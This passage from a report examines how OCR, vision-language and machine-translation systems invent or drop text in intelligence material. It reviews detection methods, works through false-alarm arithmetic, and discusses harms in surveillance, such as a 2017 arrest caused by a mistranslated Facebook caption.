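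Some models skipped the beginning, middle or end of a Uruguayan page. Others stopped transcribing and repeated the same text, often at long rows of dots, which are common in forms and ledgers. A long pen stroke can have the same effect. Arabic scribes sometimes stretch the line that joins two letters, and in *ATHAAR* (2026), a test on medieval scientific manuscripts, one such stroke led Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write 4,037 characters instead of 11.

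Vision-language models also correct spelling, though not consistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected the Spanish misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes". An analyst may want the mistakes kept, because a repeated misspelling can connect two unsigned letters to the same writer. *Quid est VERITAS?*, a 2026 paper on archival documents, mentions the opposite fault, "over-historicisation", in transcripts of eighteenth-century Russian.

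On pages with several scripts, a model may read an unclear word as a word in the wrong language. Surya, one of the models tested on the Uruguayan pages, tended to turn unclear Spanish words into English ones. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) found that five vision-language models occasionally wrote Latin letters in lines of printed Arabic, while neither of the conventional OCR programs did.

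Gardella and colleagues found that models replaced one person's name or one country with another, mostly where the print was clearly legible. Damage to the document therefore doesn't explain all such errors.

A phone photograph can lose text before any software reads it. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compared 1,475 digital pages with recaptured images of them. In 83 of the images, people could not reliably check text that was readable in the originals. The lost details included emergency contacts and a high-voltage warning.

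Blur affects some models far more than others. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested models on the script used for Hindi. Blurring the images raised DeepSeek-OCR's character error rate from 3.58 to 111.8 percent. The error rate of Unlimited-OCR, a model that blocks repeated phrases as it generates text, rose only from 3.20 to 6.14 percent, and that of EasyOCR, a conventional program, barely changed.

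Cleaning up an image can increase transcription errors. Farazi and colleagues found that sharpening lowered Qwen's error rate on handwritten Arabic lines from 70.4 to 67.2 percent, but removing noise, increasing contrast and converting to black and white all raised it. Those three steps may erase the dots that distinguish some Arabic letters. A service should therefore photograph documents in colour and keep the unprocessed files.

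With tables, software must also put each entry in the right cell. *KITAB-Bench* (Heakl, Sohail and colleagues, 2025) tested software on 456 clean, computer-generated Arabic tables. The best system scored 70.42 percent on a measure that divides the number of matching cells by the number of distinct cells in the software's output and the correct table combined. For a table of 100 cells, that means about 83 are right. A handwritten ledger without ruled lines would be harder.

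KITAB-Bench has no category for maps or stamps. A stamp puts one text on top of another, and map labels curve and run in several directions, so a program that detects straight lines of text may merge or miss the text. A vision-language model might fill in the name of the best-known place in the area.

### Error rates on the same pages

KITAB-Bench's transcription test has 3,760 images from 12 datasets, including the handwriting collections Khatt and Muharaf. Karamolegkou's team used 3,197 lines from printed Arabic books of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The table gives character error rates for OCR systems and vision-language models on the same pages.

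| Pages | Conventional OCR | Vision-language models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguayan reports, median | DocTR 5.74%, Tesseract 11.86% | Qwen 3.6 (reasoning) 1.72% | Gardella and colleagues |
| Uruguayan reports, mean | DocTR 10.23%, Tesseract 20.92% | Qwen 3.6 (reasoning) 11.17% | Gardella and colleagues |
| Printed Arabic books, median | Kraken 3.1%, Tesseract 24.6% | Five models, 10.5–20.8% | Karamolegkou and colleagues |
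| Arabic handwriting (Khatt) | Tesseract 67% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 19%, GPT-4o 45% | Heakl and colleagues |
| Arabic handwriting (Muharaf) | Tesseract 77% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 33%, GPT-4o 56% | Heakl and colleagues |

Vision-language models are clearly better at Arabic handwriting, at least compared with a program that nobody had trained on it. Even so, the best of them got a fifth to a third of the characters wrong. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. (The paper also gives two overall averages for Tesseract, 54 and 89 percent, and only the lower one fits its individual results.)

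On the printed Arabic books, however, Kraken beat every vision-language model because its developers had trained it on similar books. A service that captures an archive typed on the same few machines could likewise train Kraken on it, if it has linguists to transcribe enough pages.

The Uruguayan results also depend on the choice of average. With Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, half the pages had an error rate of 1.72 percent or less, but the mean was slightly worse than DocTR's. If all the other pages were at the median, about 17 completely wrong pages out of 175 would explain the gap between Qwen's median and mean. Without reasoning, Qwen's mean was 9.19 percent, better than DocTR's. In *ATHAAR*, the single line with 4,037 characters raised Gemini's average error rate on one manuscript collection from 18.9 to 74.3 percent.

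Some studies leave the worst failures out of their scores. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) excludes pages on which a model failed completely, for example by answering in the wrong script. This makes the remaining scores comparable, but the small model Gemma4-E2B failed completely on 29.6 percent of the Chinese pages, so its score for Chinese covers only the other pages.

Accuracy depends as much on language and period as on the model. *Quid est VERITAS?* cites character error rates of 5 to 7 percent for English manuscripts from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In *CHURRO* (2025), which covers historical handwriting in many languages, the commercial Mistral OCR scored 60.3 for Arabic and 46.2 for Persian on a scale where 100 is a perfect copy.

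Artificial damage is also a poor substitute for real damage. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) tested how well a language model could answer questions about documents after different programs had read the pages. On clean digital text, the model answered 82.5 percent of the questions correctly. After the researchers degraded the pages, the rate fell to 24.4 percent when Tesseract read them and 75.6 percent when a vision-language model did. On real scans, which were dirtier and had more text, the rate with the vision-language model was 17.6 percent.

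General benchmarks are even less useful. *OCRBench v2* (2025) has 10,000 questions covering 23 tasks, including calculation and reasoning about images, so a model's overall score doesn't show how faithfully it copies a stained page.

### Reading or guessing

Karamolegkou's team tested for guessing by printing text with some characters altered. The correct transcription was whatever appeared in the image, even if it made no sense. At the highest level of alteration, the median error rate on Arabic rose by 11 to 26 percentage points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for conventional OCR. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports a similar weakness with text in photographs, where models that could read meaningful words failed on meaningless strings.

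The models may be guessing, or they may handle unfamiliar letter sequences badly. The result is much the same for an intelligence service, because the models are least reliable on unlikely letter sequences such as code words, serial numbers and foreign names.

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that, unlike most, gives a model credit for leaving a gap where text is unreadable. The researchers blurred or covered parts of 400 cards, receipts and forms, and sorted the affected characters by whether a person could still recognise them. A model had to write the recognisable characters and leave a space for the others. GPT-4o scored 30.2 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0.

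The researchers then trained a small version of Qwen by rewarding it for following these rules, and it scored 58.1. Its results on ordinary OCR tests hardly changed, so a model can learn to leave gaps without getting worse at reading clear text.

The scores probably overstate how badly the untrained models read. GPT-4o got only 22.8 on the clear characters, which suggests that it often failed to follow the required answer format. The paper also gives identical results for the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which may be a mistake.

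A test also has to penalise a model that leaves too many gaps. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which uses Indian medical prescriptions, labels each field as clear, partial, blurred or not visible. Any answer for a field that isn't visible counts as a fabrication, but leaving a blurred field blank counts as a miss, because the annotators could still read it. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) similarly checks whether models that reject impossible questions about a document also refuse reasonable ones.

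### Asking the model to mark gaps

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to write "illegible" where it can't read the text. Gardella and colleagues did this and also told the models not to invent missing text, but the models still wrote words in unreadable regions. The prompt may not be enough because these models, like translation models, were probably trained on few examples with marked gaps.

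Prompts can work better for forms. After Farazi and colleagues instructed a model to return a null value when information was missing, it filled empty catalogue fields with ordinary text less often. A service should include such an instruction, but it should still treat a page with no "illegible" marks as unverified.

### Comparing two readers

Conventional OCR and a vision-language model would produce different readings of the ledger's last word, and a linguist could then look at the stain. Gardella and colleagues saw hints that the two kinds of program fail in different places, but did not test this systematically. Comparing two vision-language models can also reveal invented text, since different models wrote different words in the same unreadable region.

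The comparison works only if both programs read the text reasonably well. Tesseract got 77 percent of the characters wrong on the Muharaf handwriting, so it would disagree with any other program on nearly every line, and the linguist couldn't use the disagreements to decide which lines to check.

The service should also keep the two outputs separate. Farazi and colleagues instead gave Qwen both the image and Tesseract's output and asked it to correct the text. This lowered the error rate on Muharaf from 69.2 to 60.6 percent, but it helped little or made results worse on student handwriting and on manuscripts in the Maghribi style of North Africa, where Tesseract's output was misleading. Correcting the text without the image is even riskier, and in Karamolegkou's tests it made the Arabic output of six of the seven systems significantly worse.

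### Linking words to the image

Software can record where on the page each word came from. According to LDC's *Multilingual Automatic Document Classification, Analysis and Translation (MADCAT)*, the training data for this DARPA programme includes the coordinates of every line and word on handwritten Arabic and Chinese pages. If a transcript lists thirteen names but the page has only twelve, the extra name has no location to link to. The links can also reveal skipped text, because some of the ink will have no words attached.

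The links would not expose the false rifles, since *bunduqiyya* would link correctly to the stained word. They are also unreliable if a vision-language model generates them along with the text, because it could invent a location too. It is safer to have a separate program find the lines and pass them to the model one at a time.

This limits the damage from a skipped line or a loop, though the runaway output in *ATHAAR* came from a single line. A length limit would have caught it, because no handwritten line holds 4,037 characters. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that rejecting output of an implausible length did not improve any model's median error rate, but repetition affected at most 1.5 percent of the Arabic output, so removing it could hardly change a median.

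### Keeping the image beside the translation

An analyst who can't read Arabic can still check some of a translation against the page. If the word translated as "rifles" sits under a stain, the analyst can ask a linguist to check it before reporting a weapons delivery. The analyst can also count the entries in a list. An analyst who can't follow a foreign-language telephone call has fewer checks of this kind.

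The image doesn't help when the model has replaced a clearly printed name with another. It also has to be good enough to show the damage, and the recaptured pages that had lost small print were not. The service therefore also needs to keep the original paper or phone.

### How much material, and how much automation

Intelligence services combined OCR and translation long before vision-language models existed. Black, Dietzel and Hartnett describe a system for intelligence and law enforcement that scanned papers in Arabic and other languages, ran OCR, translated the text into English and searched it for keywords.

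SIDToday's *Machine Translation Success Story* (2003) gives one official figure on volume. As the Iraq war began, the NSA's network started hosting the CIA's latest Arabic translation software. The NSA's translation centre processed more than 11,000 documents that March, compared with the usual 3,000. The figure doesn't separate captured papers from other text, and more recent official figures do not appear to be public.

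In the same month, an executive at a document software company said in Washington Technology's *Translation software helps scour documents for intelligence* (2003) that many documents from the 1991 Gulf War remained untranslated. He had a product to sell, but his claim fits with how services used translation. *Machine Translation for Triage and Exploitation of Massive Text Data* (Andrews and Summers, 2008) describes the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center using machine translation to pick out the most useful material from massive foreign-language collections.

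MADCAT had a more ambitious aim, which DARPA's *MADCAT* page gives as converting images of foreign text into English automatically, "eliminating the need for linguists and analysts". However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Document Exploitation as a New Intelligence Discipline* quotes an Army colonel, Joseph Cox, listing expert translators alongside advanced automation among the work's requirements.

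ODNI's *ICD 302* (2007) sets out who oversees document exploitation across the US intelligence agencies, including the National Media Exploitation Center. A Department of Defense directive makes that centre the military's clearinghouse for captured documents and calls for rapid, broad distribution of raw data and finished products. If the raw data includes machine-read text, the page image has to be sent with it, because an analyst at another headquarters can't check the original document.

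## Detecting invented text without a correct version to compare

Researchers measure most error rates by comparing the output with a correct transcript or translation, or by having people check it. A service has neither for a new intercept, because it uses the software on calls that no linguist has transcribed yet. A detector therefore has to work from the input, the output and anything it can read from the model.

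Most detectors give each segment a score, and the service decides how bad a score has to be before someone checks the segment. Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it gives a worse score to a random invented segment than to a random genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Nearly all the published tests below use translations of written text, so they don't cover errors made in transcribing speech. In a cascade, a translation detector compares the English with the transcript, so it can't find words that the recogniser invented. When the order to hold fire became a plan to open a bridge, the English fitted the faulty Russian transcript fairly well, so the detector would probably pass it. A service needs a separate check of the transcript against the audio.

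### The model's own probabilities

The cheapest detector uses the probabilities that the model computed while writing. It averages their logarithms over the output:

length-normalised log-probability = (1/L) × [log P(w₁ | x) + log P(w₂ | x, w₁) + … + log P(w_L | x, w₁, …, w_L₋₁)]

Here *x* is the input and L is the number of tokens in the output. Dividing by L keeps sentences from scoring worse merely because they are longer. A score near zero means the model gave most of its tokens a high probability.

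*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) compared the log-probability score with other detectors on a German-English model. The detectors picked out 3,415 suspicious translations from about 1.3 million, and professional translators labelled them. Only 9 percent were inventions, and 60 percent were correct. Log-probability detected more of the inventions than any other method that needed no reference translation.

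That still leaves many false alarms. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) took the same translations and set each detector's threshold to catch 90 percent of the inventions. With the log-probability, 13.9 percent of the flagged translations were inventions, not much better than the 9 percent expected from picking at random. It did better on "fully detached" translations, which have nothing to do with the source, where 31.0 percent of the flags were right.

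Stock sentences are one reason for the weak result. Take the made-up sentence from a medicine leaflet, whose first word has a probability of 0.02 and each later word 0.5. Over ten words its score is −1.02. The correct translation, with 0.2 for the first word and 0.3 for the rest, scores −1.24, so the detector would rate the invention as the safer of the two. (Whisper's built-in threshold uses the same kind of average and has the same weakness.)

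Short outputs cause the opposite error, a false alarm on a correct translation. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a collection of translations that professionals checked for invented and missing content, includes two examples from English to Spanish. In one, the model correctly translated the one-word text "Kemet." as "Kemet.", and the translation scored −2.76. That is lower than the −2.40 for the other, in which the model turned a fragment containing little more than a date and time into a sentence about a social security bill. Many radio transmissions are a single call sign or place name, so they would set off false alarms.

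### Repeated samples and second systems

Another approach is to translate the same sentence several times and see whether the results agree. Guerreiro's team produced ten extra versions of each translation by randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout), and averaged their similarity to the original translation. Most invented translations changed from version to version, so their similarity was low. The method caught a good share of them, though fewer than the log-probability did, and it takes roughly ten times the computing.

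The extra versions can also replace a bad translation. The researchers took 200 translations flagged by log-probability and had a quality-scoring program choose the best new version of each. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 percent, and the rate of invention fell by two thirds. Fully detached translations were the hardest to repair. However, the German source texts in this test were clean. If an intercept were garbled, the program would only find a better translation of the wrong words.

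Comparing the outputs of two different systems can miss invented text, because both can produce the same invention. Guerreiro and colleagues found 44 different texts among the fully detached translations. Only four were exact copies of training sentences, but the others contained long stretches that occurred often in the training data. Vasileva and Sim later found one sentence, "The staff were very friendly and helpful", 104 times in this collection, each time for an unrelated source. They suspected that the data was synthetic, but Guerreiro's team had used an ordinary model on ordinary text, so it seems more likely that the model had learned to produce the sentence by default.

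A second model trained on the same web pages may learn to produce the same default text, and a model trained on the first model's output may copy it. Models trained on similar text will also tend to produce the same word where static obscures the speech.

Shared training data can make a cross-check between two systems much less reliable. Suppose each system invents text in 100 of 10,000 segments. If the inventions are independent, both systems will invent text in the same segment only about once, and the invented text will almost never match. If shared training data makes the second system repeat 30 of the first system's inventions, a rule that accepts whatever both systems wrote will accept all 30, and an analyst would trust them more than an unchecked translation. A service should therefore choose a second system with different training data and a different design, and treat agreement as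 weak evidence when the audio is bad.

### How much the output depended on the source

An invented sentence should depend little on the source, and some detectors try to measure this directly. ALTI, the method Dale's team used, traces how much each source word and each earlier output word contributed to each new word. It then averages the source's share over the whole translation.

In the German-English test, this method worked well for fully detached translations. At the threshold that caught 90 percent of them, 67.4 percent of the flags were correct, about twice the figure for log-probability. When the test covered inventions of all kinds, only 12.5 percent of the flags were correct, probably because two invented words in an otherwise correct twenty-word sentence barely change the average.

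Scoring each word separately avoids the averaging. One such score compares the word's probability with and without the source:

contrast = log P(word | source, earlier words) − log P(word | earlier words)

If "bridge" is just as probable when the model receives an empty source, the contrast is zero and the source gave no support for the word. For languages with plenty of data in HalOmi, this score detected invented words better than the ordinary log-probability did. ALTI's word-level scores did better still, and combining log-probabilities with ALTI worked best.

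In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) also built a detector from such contributions. They report that it beat detectors based on quality estimation for English-Chinese and German-English translation.

Attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each source word at each step, have been an unreliable way to detect invented text. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) looks for unusual patterns in these weights and reports good results, particularly for looping text in a low-resource language. On HalOmi, the method scored 0.53 for inventions, close to guessing. HalOmi's translations came from Meta's NLLB model, in which most attention components put about 75 percent of their weight on the end-of-sentence marker, whatever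 the sentence.

All these methods need access to the model's internals. An organization that runs an open model on its own computers has that access, but a customer of an online translation service usually doesn't.

### Comparing meaning across languages

Some detectors ignore the translation model and compare the two texts. A program called a sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and its developers train it to give similar vectors to sentences that mean the same in different languages. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

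cosine similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

where *u* and *v* are the vectors and |u| is the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ². The result is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. With two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96.

LaBSE, a widely used encoder of this kind, scored both Spanish examples correctly, giving 1.00 to "Kemet." and 0.09 to the social security bill. In the German-English test, 25.9 percent of its flags were right at the threshold that caught 90 percent of inventions. For fully detached text, the figure was 70.3 percent.

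BLASER-QE feeds vectors from another encoder, SONAR, into a network trained to predict how closely two sentences match in meaning. This extra training seems to help, because BLASER-QE was the best detector overall on HalOmi. SONAR also accepts speech in some languages, so a service could compare the English with the audio and catch some of the text invented in speech recognition too.

A single vector represents the whole sentence, so a small change to the sentence has little effect on the vector. Vasileva and Sim found LaBSE inadequate for detecting additions of a word or two that fit the topic, such as "North Korea" added before a mention of a missile programme. A missing "not" or a wrong digit may also leave the similarity high, although either could be the most important detail in an intercept.

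Back-translation is a simpler comparison that needs no special detector. Software translates the English back into the original language, and a person or program compares the result with the source. This should expose an English sentence on a different subject from the source. It won't expose the error in the bridge order, because "One man will open it before dawn" would translate back into Russian as something close to the faulty transcript.

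The return translation can also introduce errors. For low-resource languages, Dale and colleagues found more invented text in translation from English than into it, so the check would use the weaker direction. An analyst who reads only English could add a third translation and compare English with English, but would learn even less, because each translation can hide a problem that was visible in the one before.

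### Quality estimation and language-model judges

Quality estimation programs learn from human ratings to score a translation using only the source and the output. COMET-QE, then the leading program, missed almost all the fully detached translations in Guerreiro's test. When the researchers kept only the translations that both COMET-QE and the log-probability marked as bad, they lost nearly 80 percent of the inventions that the log-probability had found.

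The training ratings cover few translations that bad, so the program has little basis for telling a poor translation from an unrelated one. It is still useful for choosing between alternatives, and it picked the replacements in the repair experiment.

Developers can also train quality estimation programs on invented text, as Vasileva and Sim did with artificial additions in 13 language pairs. Their word-alignment check found 17 of the 22 small additions in their Italian translations but raised 59 false alarms. The retrained program avoided those false alarms but found only four of the additions. Flagging anything that either method flagged gave the same result as word alignment alone.

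The better method depended on the kind of addition. Alignment found 95 percent of the additions that linguists had reported during post-editing, while quality estimation found 36 percent. On another internal set, quality estimation found 54 percent with hardly any false alarms. Alignment found 34 percent, and four in five of its flags were wrong.

A language model can also read the source and the translation and judge whether the translation contains invented text. Benkirane, Gongas and Pelles (2024), in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, tested this in 16 translation directions. They scored the judgments with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect decisions. In high-resource languages, Llama3-70B beat the previous best method by up to 0.16. Language models had a smaller advantage in low-resource languages,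 where Claude Sonnet was the best of them.

The judge models in that study are two years old, and current models probably do better. But a model that can't translate Dinka is poorly equipped to judge a Dinka translation, and it will tend to approve one that reads well. Using the same model to translate and judge also reintroduces the problem of shared errors.

### Aligning words to the audio

For speech, forced alignment is the closest equivalent to matching words between source and translation. A forced aligner takes a recording and its transcript, finds the most likely start and end time for each word, and scores how well the sound fits the word. *OTTAWA* (2024) similarly uses an aligner on text to look for added and omitted content.

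If a recogniser outputs "bring the other weapons too" for twenty seconds of hiss, an aligner, which matches words to audio, will still assign each word a time, but the low alignment scores are a sign that something is wrong. Timing also helps, since nobody says 40 words in two seconds. The aligner should be a separate program, preferably a CTC model, because Whisper's timestamps come from the same decoder that produced the words.

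This check is poor at catching wrong words that roughly match the sound. On police radio, one recogniser wrote "nice to meet you" for "935", and an aligner might score that as an acceptable match. On a bad line, real words also get low scores, so the check would raise most of its false alarms on the recordings that most need checking. It also requires a model of the language's sounds, which may not exist for a small language or a dialect.

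### Detectors in low-resource languages

HalOmi gives the best direct evidence on translation. Its 18 translation directions include Arabic, Russian, Chinese and the low-resource languages Kashmiri, Yoruba and Manipuri. The best detector of invented content scored 0.89 in well-resourced languages and 0.79 in low-resource ones. The table gives scores for detecting invented and omitted content together in translations into English.

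| From | Log-probability | ALTI | LaBSE | COMET-QE | BLASER-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Russian | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Kashmiri | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Yoruba | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Manipuri | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

LaBSE detects invented text well in Arabic and Russian but is close to chance in Kashmiri, probably because it saw little of the language in training. The log-probability does better there because it comes from the translation model itself. BLASER-QE does best in five of the six languages, but even it scores only 0.70 in Kashmiri. These results come from one small NLLB model and fewer than 200 translations per direction, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

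Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from a different task in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026). They asked four language models factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three sets of questions covered countries, capitals and official languages, and two were multiple-choice tests in science and the humanities. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination.

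When tested on capitals, the models were on average 66 percent less accurate in Urdu than in English. The AUC of a detector that reads the model's internal values was only 11 percent lower, at about 0.70 instead of 0.79. The 11 percent figure understates the detector's loss, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. Measured above that baseline, the detector's performance fell by about 30 percent, still less than half the models' drop in accuracy.

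The detector had training examples in each language, though. When Datta and colleagues trained a similar detector only on English and tested it on Urdu, its score for capitals fell by about a third, almost to chance. Training on all five languages together recovered most of the loss. A service would therefore need linguists to supply some labelled examples in each language it covers.

It is an open question whether a detector that works on questions about capital cities would work on a Pashto translation. Ralethe and Buys (2026) offer a test closer to an analyst's concerns, with false dates, names, numbers and places in English and four South African languages. They made the errors artificially, which may limit how far any results carry over.

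### The Sinhala study

In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) combined three signals to detect invented text in translations from Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, into English: a detector trained to mark invented words, the log-probability, and LaBSE similarity. Since nobody had labelled real errors for this language pair, they made 45,000 examples from 7,500 sentences by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites, exchanging subject and object, and having a model rewrite the English loosely.

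On a test set in which half the translations were false, the trained detector had an AUC of 0.972, compared with 0.880 for the log-probability and 0.882 for LaBSE. Combining the three signals helped very little. The weights first proposed (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) lowered the F1 score to 0.927, from 0.963 for the trained detector alone. The best weights were 0 for the log-probability and 0.1 for LaBSE, which left F1 unchanged and raised the AUC to 0.979.

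The trained detector uses the Sinhala source. When the researchers paired correct English sentences with the wrong Sinhala, it flagged every one. But a version trained without any Sinhala still scored 0.850, so the artificial errors also left clues in the English that text a system really invented might not contain.

Earlier work also suggests that a service that chooses its detector by testing on artificial errors might choose the wrong one. Guerreiro's team found that a detector trained on artificial errors was among the worst on real ones. In HalOmi, log-probability scored higher than ALTI, 0.79 to 0.74, on inventions that the model produced normally. When the researchers deliberately weakened the model's link to the source, ALTI scored higher, 0.83 to 0.72.

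Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then ran eight translation systems on 1,485 real Sinhala sentences. The trained detector flagged the fewest translations from the smaller NLLB model (51) and the most from OPUS-MT (433). Nobody checked these translations by hand, so the counts are not error rates. The detector had wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of correct human translations. At that rate, it would flag about 67 of 1,485 perfect translations, compared with the 51 it flagged from the smaller NLLB model and 70 from the larger one. The flags for both NLLB models could therefore all be false alarms, but this is a much less plausible explanation for the 433 from OPUS-MT.

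Two of the likely causes of false alarms would also affect intercepts. The detector tends to flag synonyms, such as "stated" for "said". It also flags subjects that spoken Sinhala leaves out and the translation adds because English grammar requires them. Russian and Arabic speakers often drop the subject too. The added subject is sometimes right and sometimes invented, as with the man who opens the bridge.

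### False alarms and scarce linguists

The value of a flag depends on how common inventions are. Take 10,000 segments, of which 1 percent contain invented text, and a detector with a sensitivity of 80 percent (it flags 80 percent of the inventions) and a specificity of 95 percent (it passes 95 percent of the sound segments). There are 100 inventions, so the detector catches 80 and misses 20. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 sound segments, which makes 495 false alarms. Of its 575 flags, 80 are right, or about 14 percent. The same detector gives very different results at other rates:

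| Segments with invented text | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |

A detector may therefore look poor on clear Arabic news and useful on bad recordings in a small language, even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. The Sinhala researchers had this problem when thresholds they had tuned on artificial data, half of it false, flagged too many real translations.

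A specificity of 95 percent may also be optimistic. At the threshold where LaBSE caught 90 percent of the German-English inventions, it also flagged about 27 percent of the other translations. If 1 percent of the text were invented, only about 3 percent of its flags would be right. Ordinary material should give fewer false alarms, since the researchers had picked suspicious translations. About a third of those without inventions also had other errors that a linguist might want to see anyway.

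Even flags that are right only 14 percent of the time can save a linguist a lot of work. At two minutes per check, the 575 flagged segments take about 19 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. Checking 575 segments at random would find about six inventions instead of 80. But deleting every flagged segment would remove 495 sound ones along with the 80 inventions, so the service should keep the flagged text and mark it as doubtful.

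If the linguists have time for only 200 segments, the choice should depend on how the text will be used as well as on the detector's score. A segment that names a man and a meeting place should be checked first if someone plans to act on it, even if it is less suspicious than a likely invention such as "thank you for watching." Loops don't need a linguist. In Guerreiro's test, a simple count of repeated phrases found 32 of 86 looping translations with no false alarms, and the service could automatically send such segments back through the software.

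The 20 missed inventions are now among 9,425 unflagged segments, or about one in 470. The risk is lower than before, but the remaining inventions are the kinds the detector can't pick up, such as a plausible name or an extra word. A linguist needs to check any segment going into a report, flagged or not. When she confirms an invention, she should also check the segments after it, because a recogniser that uses its earlier text as context may have carried the error forward.

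## What happens when no linguist checks the output

How much harm an invented sentence does depends on how the service uses the text. In sorting, software selects the calls that someone will listen to, so an error can mean that no one ever hears a call. In gisting, an error changes what the reader thinks the speakers talked about. In reporting and targeting, the text supports an action, and an error can lead to the arrest or death of the wrong person.

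### Sorting

Suppose a service searches the transcripts of 100,000 calls for the word "weapons" (the numbers are made up). People mention weapons in 200 of the calls, and the recogniser catches the word in 150 of them. It also invents text in 2 percent of the other calls, and one invention in twenty mentions weapons, which adds about 100 false hits. The search returns about 250 calls, and in about 60 percent of them someone actually mentioned weapons.

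One in twenty may be too low. Nearly a fifth of the invented passages that Koenecke's team found contained violence, sexual content or stereotypes, so invented text may match a list of threatening words more often than ordinary small talk does.

A linguist who plays the 250 calls can discard the false hits in a few hours. The 50 missed calls are a bigger problem, because nobody has a reason to play them. A search for "fire" in Russian or English would miss the order to hold fire in the constructed example, which came out as a plan to open a bridge. If the recogniser had marked two words as garbled instead, the service could have searched for damaged passages and sent them to a linguist, but the fluent sentence shows no sign of the error.

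The service may also think its search works better than it does. It can learn that 60 percent of the hits are right by reviewing them, but it would have to listen to calls the search rejected to learn that the search missed a quarter of the real mentions.

False hits also build up when a service keeps them in a file on each person. With these numbers, a call that has nothing to do with weapons has a 0.1 percent chance of a false hit. Over 1,000 such calls, the chance of at least one false hit is 63 percent if the errors are independent. People who talk a lot or have a bad line would look more suspicious.

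The Israeli army sorts Palestinians' conversations by the words in them, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. One source described a language model that searches for people using words that indicate "troublemaking". Two sources said small models help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. Far more people are angry than are planning an attack, so such a search would flag many harmless people even if the transcripts were perfect.

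### Gisting

A summary keeps whatever seems most important. If the transcript of a four-minute conversation about a cousin's wedding includes one invented sentence about weapons, the summary will probably start with the weapons. It will also leave out the repeated phrases and the stray "thank you for watching" that would have shown a reader that the recogniser was working badly.

The gist then affects how the analyst reads the next call. If the first gist mentions weapons, "bring the other ones" in the second call seems to refer to rifles. An invented name can do more damage if the service adds it to the list of names it gives the recogniser. If the recogniser then produces the name in another call on a bad line, the two calls seem to confirm each other, although the name in both comes from one invention.

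Analysts may not even read the gist. In an Associated Press investigation published in February 2025, an intelligence officer said the Israeli military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages. He searches the results for terms and patterns, such as conversations between two particular people in a 50-page document. Azure can also find passages in which people give each other directions, and the military can compare these with its own systems to work out locations.

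A person's profile shows the time of each intercepted call and the names and numbers of the people on it. Listening to the audio, or even seeing a translated transcript, takes an extra step, so an officer in a hurry could treat a call as a link between two people without knowing what they said.

### Reporting and targeting

There is little public evidence of machine text leading to an arrest or a strike. Services keep such material secret, and the Associated Press's sources said it is extremely hard to tell when AI caused an error, because targeting combines AI with many other kinds of intelligence. The lack of public cases therefore doesn't mean such errors are rare.

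The grades in this table are for one claim only, that a wrong machine transcription or translation caused harm or nearly did.

| Case | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest over a greeting, 2017 | Press reports and the company's apology | Strong |
| "Payment" confused with part of a grenade launcher | One unnamed Israeli officer, who says he caught the error | Moderate |
| Other Israeli targeting mistakes based on wrong translations | The same officer, without details | Weak |
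| West Bank arrests based on machine-made Hebrew | Unnamed sources who describe the practice but no particular error | Weak |
| Exam list in suspects' files | One unnamed officer, who mentions no translation error | None |
| Near-boarding of a Chinese ship, 2026 | Several unnamed sources, who blame a chatbot's analysis | None |

### A greeting that became a threat

The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post, retells the best-supported case. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the Israeli police took the post for a threat, arrested the man and questioned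 him for several hours. Press reports at the time said no Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption before the arrest. The police released him, and Facebook apologised for the error.

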